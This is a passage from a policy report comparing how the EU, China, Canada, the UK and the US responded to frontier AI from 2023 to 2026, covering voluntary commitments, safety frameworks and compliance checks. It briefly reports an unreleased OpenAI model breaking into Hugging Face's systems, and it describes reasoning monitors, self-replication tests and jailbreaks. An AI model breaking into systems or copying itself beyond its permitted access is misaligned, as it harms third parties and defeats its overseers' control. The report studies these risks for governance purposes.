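An EU law also needs the approval of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and three of the largest member states objected. Talks stalled on November 10, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany welcomed the Act as a whole but asked for a framework that "fosters innovation and competition". For general-purpose models, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through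 codes of conduct" and no "un-tested norms", Rinke reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks came from how people applied it.

The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" is confusing, and Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) describes the commitments as voluntary but binding, which doesn't clarify it much. Developers would have written model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and a European body would have drawn up guidelines. The Decoder reported that there would have been no sanctions at first, and Agence Europe reported that sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches of the code. The proposal was somewhat firmer than the White House commitments but much weaker than Parliament's text.

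The three governments were mainly concerned about industry. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both prominent developers, stood to gain from lighter rules. An earlier proposal would have bound only the biggest providers, most of them American, and the three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European companies less. Their objection to "un-tested norms" is closer to a concern about technical capacity, but they doubted that the rules would work, and a larger staff in Brussels would not have resolved that doubt. The EU therefore came close to relying on something like promises, mostly for reasons that had little to do with its shortage of experts.

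Negotiators reached a provisional compromise on foundation models during a 22-hour session on December 6 and 7. According to Agence Europe, it fell between the codes of conduct and the stricter rules for the most powerful models that Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed. Every foundation model would have to meet transparency requirements before it went on the market, according to the Council's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). "High impact" models, with capabilities well above the average, would face a stricter regime.

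The deal also changed who would test models. A new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules, and a panel of independent scientists would warn of serious risks and help classify and test models, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* lists testing among the AI Office's own duties. The EU had thus taken on testing, which requires staff, compute and access to models, before it had assembled any of these for the purpose.

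The EU also gave itself time, because most of the AI Act would apply only two years after it entered into force. For the interim, the Commission planned an AI Pact in which companies would promise to follow parts of the Act early. Like the White House commitments, the pact was a voluntary measure for the period before binding rules applied, but the EU had already agreed on its law.

### The Commission's technical staff

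The Commission did have a team of algorithm specialists in 2023, but their job was to help supervise large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. They worked at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in Seville that April, according to a page on the Commission's website. Technology Times reported that the centre planned to have 30 to 40 staff and had received over 500 applications. Its first projects included racial bias in search results and the way social networks recommend posts.

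Officials at the launch called ChatGPT "one more reason" for the centre. But by late 2024, when the centre had 35 full-time staff, the Commission had not designated any language model company for this kind of supervision, according to FedScoop's *Europe’s fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges*. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to cooperate with investigators, including by providing data, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission therefore had in-house specialists and a legal right to information, which is more than Washington or London had for frontier models. But the Commission's specialists and legal right were for search engines and social networks.

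Pay was also a problem at the centre, as it was in other governments. Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, told FedScoop that salaries at the centre and the AI Office did not attract people from technology companies, and that the centre seemed to have hired mainly former academics. A researcher at the centre said the biggest challenge was the lack of any standard method for evaluating algorithms. Prabhakar had made a similar point in Aspen about testing AI models.

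The planned staff of 30 to 40 people is not far above the 22 AI positions that NIST listed in 2022. The 30 to 40 figure excludes researchers elsewhere in the Commission and in national governments, such as the French team PEReN, which had built a tool to study TikTok's recommendations. Still, the EU probably had about as little capacity to test frontier models in 2023 as the United States did.

### China's Interim Measures

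China issued binding rules about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Seven agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on July 10, and the rules took effect on August 15.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public, even if the model is dangerous. Biden's executive order, by contrast, required companies to report their plans before training.

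Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. They must also take steps against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. During inspections, providers must explain their training data and algorithms and give officials technical help. If a provider refuses to correct violations, officials can order it to suspend its service.

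The agencies relied on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, so they did not need a new statute. They took the filing procedure from rules on recommendation algorithms that had been in force since March 2022. The White House had no comparable laws when it asked companies for voluntary commitments in July 2023.

### How a model passes in China

A company in China starts by testing its own model. In February 2024 the national standards committee TC260 published detailed instructions for this. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks and describes three sets of test questions for companies to build.

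| What the questions test | Questions in the set | Drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 (recommended) | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are clean |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 (recommended) | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The company applies the first test using human checkers, a list of forbidden keywords and a classifier, a program trained to recognise bad content. It also checks the training data. It can't use any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". When human checkers sample at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, 96 percent must be clean.

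These samples are large enough that luck matters little. If a model gives clean answers to 88 percent of the questions in a set of 2,000, its chance of reaching 90 percent on a random 1,000 of them is about 0.4 percent. The greater weakness is that the company writes the questions, so it can raise its score by choosing easier ones. It can also hire an outside firm to conduct the assessment, or conduct it all itself if the people legally responsible sign the report.

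The results go to the regulator, which then does its own testing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that companies give provincial offices of the CAC test accounts so that officials can try a model before its release. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company retrains it and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. The study drew partly on interviews in 2024 with Chinese lawyers, some of whom said that the CAC had passed the testing to outside agencies.

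Financial Times reporting from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, supports this account. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team came to the office and conducted the audit in a conference room. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its competitors for advice, and passed on the second attempt after months of work.

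Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The Hangzhou company's experience fits Sheehan's view better, because it couldn't launch its chatbot until officials accepted its filing.

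The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert, which implies about 64 registrations in 2023. MLex (2025) reported a total of 439 by June 2025. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the volume and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models.

This testing mainly targets political content. Zou and Zhang describe the safety of information content as a particular concern of the Measures, and the Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls control of information the government's top priority, with lighter pre-release duties for other risks. In the 2024 standard, the first eight of the 31 risks come under "socialist core values". These eight include subversion and harm to the state's image, but also terrorism and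 pornography, which many other governments restrict.

A company cannot pass simply by making its model refuse to discuss politics, because the questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". But the model may refuse up to 5 percent of the questions it should answer. The Financial Times found that most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 4, 1989, and that some companies blocked every question about President Xi Jinping.

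The standard also says companies must "pay close attention" to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. These dangers closely resemble those in the White House's red-teaming pledge. The standard has no set of questions or pass mark for them, so a Chinese company had about as much freedom in this area as an American one. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on the 2024 document, keeps the 90 percent pass mark for content.

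It is unclear how many people in the Chinese government could have tested a frontier model for weapons risks in 2023. Several state research institutes helped to write the 2024 standard, but so did Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and other companies that would have to follow it. Chinese officials, like the White House, relied on the industry's knowledge to write their requirements, but unlike the White House they could make those requirements binding and see a model before its public release.

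### Canada's voluntary code

Canada had an AI bill and a community of leading researchers before it turned to a voluntary code. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which passed second reading in the House of Commons in April 2023, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. While the bill was pending, Canada had no general statute on AI.

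On September 27, 2023, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage general-purpose generative AI. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) announced that it took effect immediately. The OECD (2026) lists the code's six aims as accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. Companies that make a system widely available are expected to do more. The code went beyond the White House commitments by covering systems already in use and companies that only managed them. Companies were to carry out the measures themselves, including any testing.

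In its *Question Period Note*, a briefing for answering questions in Parliament, the Government of Canada justified the code by citing growing international concern caused by ChatGPT and an "urgent need for guardrails". It consulted on the code that summer and published it within weeks. Clodman (2023) described the code as a bridge in *Canada releases voluntary generative AI Code*, using the same word the White House had used for its own commitments two weeks earlier.

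A lack of experts in Canada is an unlikely explanation. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal were among the founders of modern AI, and both cities had large research communities. It is unclear how many government officials could have tested a frontier model, but the government could have hired or contracted some of these university researchers, as the British taskforce did with academics from Oxford and Cambridge. It would still have needed the developers' consent to test an unreleased model, and most of the developers were American.

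The bill died when the government ended the parliamentary session ahead of the 2025 election, and any successor would have to start again in the new Parliament. Canada had meant the code to last until a law replaced it, and continued to recruit companies to it after the bill failed. In March 2025, Champagne announced six more signatories, a guide to help managers follow the code and a new advisory group on AI safety, according to the National Law Review.

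### The third prediction

The table compares the three governments on capacity, authority, the measure they chose and who was to test models.

| | EU | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capacity in 2023 | Centre planned for 30–40 staff, working on online platforms | Unclear for frontier risks; experienced in controlling content | Unclear in government; strong in universities |
| Existing legal authority | Privacy and platform laws; AI bill from 2021 | Cybersecurity, data and privacy laws; algorithm filing | No general AI law; bill from 2022 |
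| Measure chosen | Binding law, agreed in December 2023 | Binding rules, in force from August 2023 | Voluntary code, September 2023 |
| Who was to test | Developers, and the AI Office for advanced models | Companies, then the regulator | Companies |

The EU chose binding rules even though it had very little capacity to test frontier models, contrary to the prediction. This is good evidence against the strong form of the capacity explanation, that governments had no useful alternative to voluntary commitments.

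In 2023 and 2024, the EU had only voluntary promises while it legislated for a later date, when it would have more staff. Its example shows that a government can pass a law first and hire the experts afterwards. Hiring was slow, and the AI Office was still adding 38 people to monitor companies in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). If the EU turns out to enforce the law badly, that would support the more modest claim that thin capacity makes binding rules less effective, but it would not explain why another government chose voluntary promises.

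China is a less direct test because it seems to have had plenty of the capacity its rules required. An official judging whether a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square is acceptable needs to know the Party's line but hardly any machine learning. China had already run a large censorship system for two decades.

The Chinese standard offers some support for the weak form, that limited capacity makes voluntary measures more attractive. Officials set numerical pass marks for content, which they knew how to judge, but asked companies only to pay attention to self-replication and biological weapons, for which no settled tests existed. They may also have cared much more about political content, however, and the standard would look the same in either case.

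Canada acted as predicted, but its reason fits the bridge-to-law explanation at least as well. Its government wanted something in place quickly while Parliament considered a bill. The bill's failure shows how a temporary measure can become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome.

Comparing these three governments cannot isolate the effect of technical capacity, because they differ in too many other ways. The EU has a huge market and a small AI industry of its own, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, so foreign companies that could hardly give up that market would bear much of the cost of its rules. Canada has a much smaller market and less power to make American developers accept its terms. Chinese regulators did not have to persuade a divided legislature. The evidence on capacity is also uneven, since a rough staff count exists only for the EU, and it covers people who worked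 on other technology.

Each government's response matched the laws and bills it already had when ChatGPT appeared more closely than it matched the government's technical capacity. China could build on laws already in force and had binding rules within months. The EU had a bill well under way and added general-purpose models to it. Canada's bill was further from passage, so its government issued a voluntary code in the meantime. The United States had no comparable bill near passage and began with voluntary commitments from companies, then used an old defence law to require reports. Britain's response is consistent with this pattern, since by the end of October 2023 it had built a team that could test frontier models, yet Sunak still saw no reason to rush into regulation.

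## The Bletchley and Seoul agreements

Britain brought the companies' promises to an international setting in November 2023, when it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Before the summit, the UK government had encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies so that outsiders could see how they were carrying out their existing voluntary commitments, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Six months after Bletchley, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies and to set limits in them on the risks they would accept.

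### What Bletchley settled about access

On November 2, the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the EU and nine companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The companies were the first seven White House signatories, plus Mistral AI of France and Elon Musk's xAI. China had joined the summit's general declaration the day before, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the session agreed, does not name it as a participant.

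The participants agreed in that statement that models should be tested both before and after release, and that developers were responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluated frontier models developed in their countries. The statement contains no promise by any company to give a government a model, and does not specify which version outsiders would get, for how long, or what would happen if the model failed. In a press release, the UK government described the outcome as a move away from leaving judgements about safety solely to the companies. This accurately described what governments wanted, but they had gained no new power to examine a model.

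Some developers may have promised more in private. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says four of them agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. It cites a Politico report that three had not done so by late April 2024.

The statement gave the main role to the country where a model was developed, which usually meant the United States. Governments also planned to invest in their own ability to test models, "depending on their circumstances". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution. The institute's first milestone was to be ready to assess the models due in 2024.

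### The Seoul commitments step by step

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from May 21, 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Under the commitments, each company should publish a safety framework that explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The nonprofit evaluator METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, as it recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

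The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), takes a company through five steps:

1. It assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them and monitors how close its models are to crossing them.
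3. It describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, it must not develop or deploy the model "at all".
5. It publishes a framework covering all this by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The fourth step depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. A company can therefore release a model capable of explaining how to make a biological weapon if the company judges that its safeguards will prevent users from getting that information. The company decides both how much risk is intolerable and whether its safeguards are good enough.

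Companies also promised to assign staff and resources to the work and to disclose how they were doing it, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

### How one threshold worked

OpenAI reached one of its highest thresholds in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

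A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. It isolated Astra's test environments, strengthened the protection of the weights, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and flag risky actions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security standard, and said it would work with government agencies to test the model. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path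 to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. It then prepared Astra for release with stronger protections against misuse.

So the threshold triggered extra safeguards but did not block the release. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting when it merely could not rule out the danger. But the definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be. To check OpenAI's conclusion, an outsider would need the model and a team of security specialists. OpenAI was also changing the rules while it applied them. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

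OpenAI had separately paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, but it attributed the pause to a security incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What changed from July 2023

The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that closely follows the eight White House pledges, including red-teaming and helping with the world's greatest challenges. Britain and South Korea in effect extended the American list to companies in other countries and added the safety frameworks.

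| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful than the frontier of the time | Match or exceed the most advanced models |
| Limits on risk | None | Thresholds that each company sets |
| If a model passes the limit | No limit to pass | Reduce the risk, or do not develop or deploy |
| Deadline | None | Publish a framework by February 2025 |
| Role of governments | Receive some information | Home government advises on thresholds and receives more detail, "as appropriate" |

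The wider scope covered new models that only equalled GPT-4, which the July text had left out. The deadline was also an improvement, because anyone could check online whether a company had published a framework on time.

Governments gained less at the Seoul summit. A company's "home government" is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Britain co-hosted the summit but was home to none of the signatories, because Google signed for its London-based subsidiary, DeepMind. Twenty-seven countries and the EU declared that they intended to work on defining thresholds themselves, but companies did not have to wait for them to finish.

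By May 2024 the UK institute had begun testing models before release. At Seoul that month, the British government again asked developers for voluntary commitments, and the text did not guarantee the institute access to any model. Britain's limited legal reach explains this better than a shortage of testers does, because most of the developers were foreign.

### Who signed and who published

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen original signatories. Seven were from outside the United States: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China). Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government did not join the summit's main declaration. The other nine were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection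 AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Four more companies joined later: the chipmaker NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The official list, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained new names as late as February 7, 2025, days before the Paris summit.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks well before the deadline, and several other companies published theirs in the week of the summit. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported on February 19 that most of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. xAI had a draft by the deadline but did not publish its final version until August.

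By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counted at least twelve, more than half of them announced that year. Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, lists six signatories that had not published one, namely 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Adding IBM and Samsung, which are in neither group, gives the eight signatories without a framework counted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, had never signed.

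### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company could have scored 51 percent by copying its peers' best practice on every criterion. The table lists these scores alongside METR's record of whether each framework has capability thresholds and conditions for halting work.

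| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
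| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twenty signatories had published a framework with all three elements. A framework without a capability threshold does not necessarily break the Seoul promise, because companies may define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk. Omitting the conditions for halting is harder to excuse, because the commitment not to develop or deploy a model in extreme cases is the strongest part of the agreement.

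The SaferAI scores call for some caution because they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a framework can score well even if its thresholds are far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. But the study's more specific findings don't depend on the ranking. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could check, and none committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

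### Later changes

Under the Seoul text, companies may revise their approach if they publish the changes and their reasons. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The Seoul commitments contain no exception for what rivals do.

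Google DeepMind made a similar change. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of its framework let the company weigh how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. The new version also made one threshold vaguer by no longer giving a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and removed specific capability thresholds from its February draft. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber skills. The researchers found no clear justification for either company's changes, although giving reasons was part of the Seoul promise.

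Anthropic's change was larger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the commitment that Anthropic would pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Third, governments had been slow to act.

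In place of the old commitment, Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and promised to publish risk reports every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it more honest to admit this than to break them quietly. Anthropic later clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, though this gives outsiders much less assurance than a promise would.

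### A shared practice with private limits

Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, predicted in the British announcement that the Seoul agreement would speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. He was largely right about the spread of frameworks. Three companies had them before Seoul and twelve had them by the end of 2025, although some might have followed the example of Anthropic and others even without a summit.

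Some evidence also suggests that frameworks changed what companies did. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. Its early policy was precise enough for the company to identify a violation. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed tests.

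That episode also supports the main objection, that a company can loosen any limit it sets for itself. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below their thresholds, and recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. The commitments provide for neither independent verification nor enforcement. Clauses about rivals add to the danger because if one company lowers its standards, others may treat that as permission to lower theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

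Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in 2024 but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Legal enforcement makes a framework's wording more important, but it also gives companies a reason to keep it vague.

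## Checking whether companies kept their promises

Neither the White House nor the hosts of the Seoul summit set up a body to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. A government that wants to know has to look for evidence itself, and how easily it can get that evidence depends on where it is. Companies publish some of it, some can be found by testing models that anyone can use, and some is in companies' internal records and systems. Evidence about incidents that only the company can see is the hardest to get.

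| Where the evidence is | Example of a promise | What a government can do alone | What it needs from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Publish a safety report | Read it and note the date | Nothing, unless it doubts the contents |
| A model's behaviour | Watermark AI-generated images | Test the released product | Access to unreleased versions |
| Inside the company | Restrict access to model weights | Very little | Records, interviews, inspections |
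| Incidents only the company can see | Share information about safety risks | Look for incidents in its own tests | Prompt and complete disclosure |

Hiring more experts would help a government most in checking promises about how a model behaves. Reading public documents takes few experts, and inspecting a company's records requires the company's consent or a law that compels it, however many experts the government has.

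### What companies made public

In the fullest check of the White House pledges, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on their checklist of 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published about themselves by December 31, 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

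| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

On average, companies documented about half of what they had promised. The published paper gives the figure as 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results.

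Companies met some indicators far more often than others. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US institute access to their models. Companies scored an average of 34 percent on rewards for reporting flaws, which is surprisingly low for a pledge that works only if outsiders hear about it.

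The pledge to secure model weights had the lowest average score, 17 percent. It has three indicators, one for each measure in the pledge, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on all of them. According to the company tables in the full version by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, and Amazon and Google got one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7 percent. These five companies averaged 53 percent. The paper also gives the average for all 16 companies as 22.9 percent in one place, but this can't be right, because the five would then have averaged 73 percent, and none scored above 67.

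The scoring treated companies unevenly when a pledge did not fit their business. Half of the signatories had no flagship model that made audio or images, and the researchers by default gave each of them the full four points for marking AI-generated content. Those points made up 4 of Inflection's 11. Without those indicators, it would have scored 7 out of 26, or 27 percent instead of 37. But signatories that mostly did not develop models got zeros for the security of model weights, so the low average for that pledge partly reflects who signed it.

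Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74 percent on average, compared with 41 percent for the other signatories. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Neither gap is good evidence that the forum or the pledges changed what companies did, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The forum's members also include the largest developers, which have the staff to write long safety reports, and OpenAI had published one on GPT-4 months before the pledges existed. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report on their progress six months after making such commitments, partly so that outsiders could see what had changed.

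One study praised Anthropic for a web page listing its commitments and what it had done about each, although the company had removed the White House pledges from its website months before the study appeared.

### Disclosure and conduct

The study measures what companies disclosed, which can be better or worse than what they did. As Wang and colleagues acknowledged, only the pledge on public reports obliged companies to publish anything. A company with an excellent programme for detecting insider threats might say nothing about it, since a description could help the insiders, and would then get the same zero as a company with no programme. Meta, by contrast, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

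Asking companies directly tends to produce more of the same kind of evidence. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for a statement on each numbered pledge. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon with a general account of its red-teaming, partnerships and watermarks. On security, the reply described how Amazon encrypts customers' data but not how it protects its own model weights. Google addressed the pledges in order. As evidence of information sharing, it cited its signing of the Seoul commitments, which were a newer set of promises. Neither company's account of its red-teaming included any results.

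### A dispute about self-replication

Vague wording can make it impossible to decide whether a company has kept a promise, even when everyone agrees on the facts. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the red-teaming pledge. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test for self-replication specifically, but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

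Meta's reply is only a partial answer. A model that could break into computers could spread more easily, but ARC also tested whether GPT-4 could earn money and set up copies of itself on rented servers, which a cyber test might miss. Wang and colleagues later gave Meta no point for covering the listed risks, partly because they found no evidence of tests for self-replication. However, companies had pledged only to give the subject "significant attention", and Meta could argue that a related test was enough. It could also have argued that the pledge did not cover a model no more powerful than GPT-4.

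Assessors also disagreed about OpenAI's bug bounty programme. Stein-Perlman thought it fell short because it excluded problems with the models themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI may have widened the programme between the two assessments. But Stein-Perlman also thought the pledge was worded so loosely that a programme with many exclusions "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met it with programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

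### When a broken promise is a deceptive claim

Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2023 that a company that breaks a public promise may violate the US ban on deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally has to show that the company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

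This could make some promises enforceable without a new statute. Amazon, for example, has said that every image or video its Nova models generate carries a digital watermark. If investigators generated a few hundred images and found no watermark in many of them, they would have good evidence that the claim was false. In its reply to the Brennan Center, Amazon also claimed its models had "best-in-class security". Courts often treat such boasts as sales talk because there is no clear way to prove them false.

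The vaguer White House pledges are just as hard to prove false, and even a precise pledge might fail the materiality test. A business choosing a chatbot probably cares whether the supplier encrypts its data, but the FTC would struggle to show that customers chose one because its maker promised the White House it would watch for insider threats.

Unlike the public, the FTC can compel a company under investigation to hand over documents, so a deception case could reach evidence that companies could keep private under the pledges. But a first violation usually ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. The law also gives cautious companies a reason to publish less, since a specific claim is easier to prove false than a vague one. This discourages the fuller disclosure that Wang and colleagues wanted.

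### What a model's behaviour reveals

Testers could check a company's watermark by generating 300 images. If the company's detection tool finds the mark in all of them, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent. They could then crop and compress the images to see whether the mark survives, and run the tool on ordinary photographs to count false alarms. These tests would be much better evidence of the company's conduct than the documents that Wang and colleagues scored.

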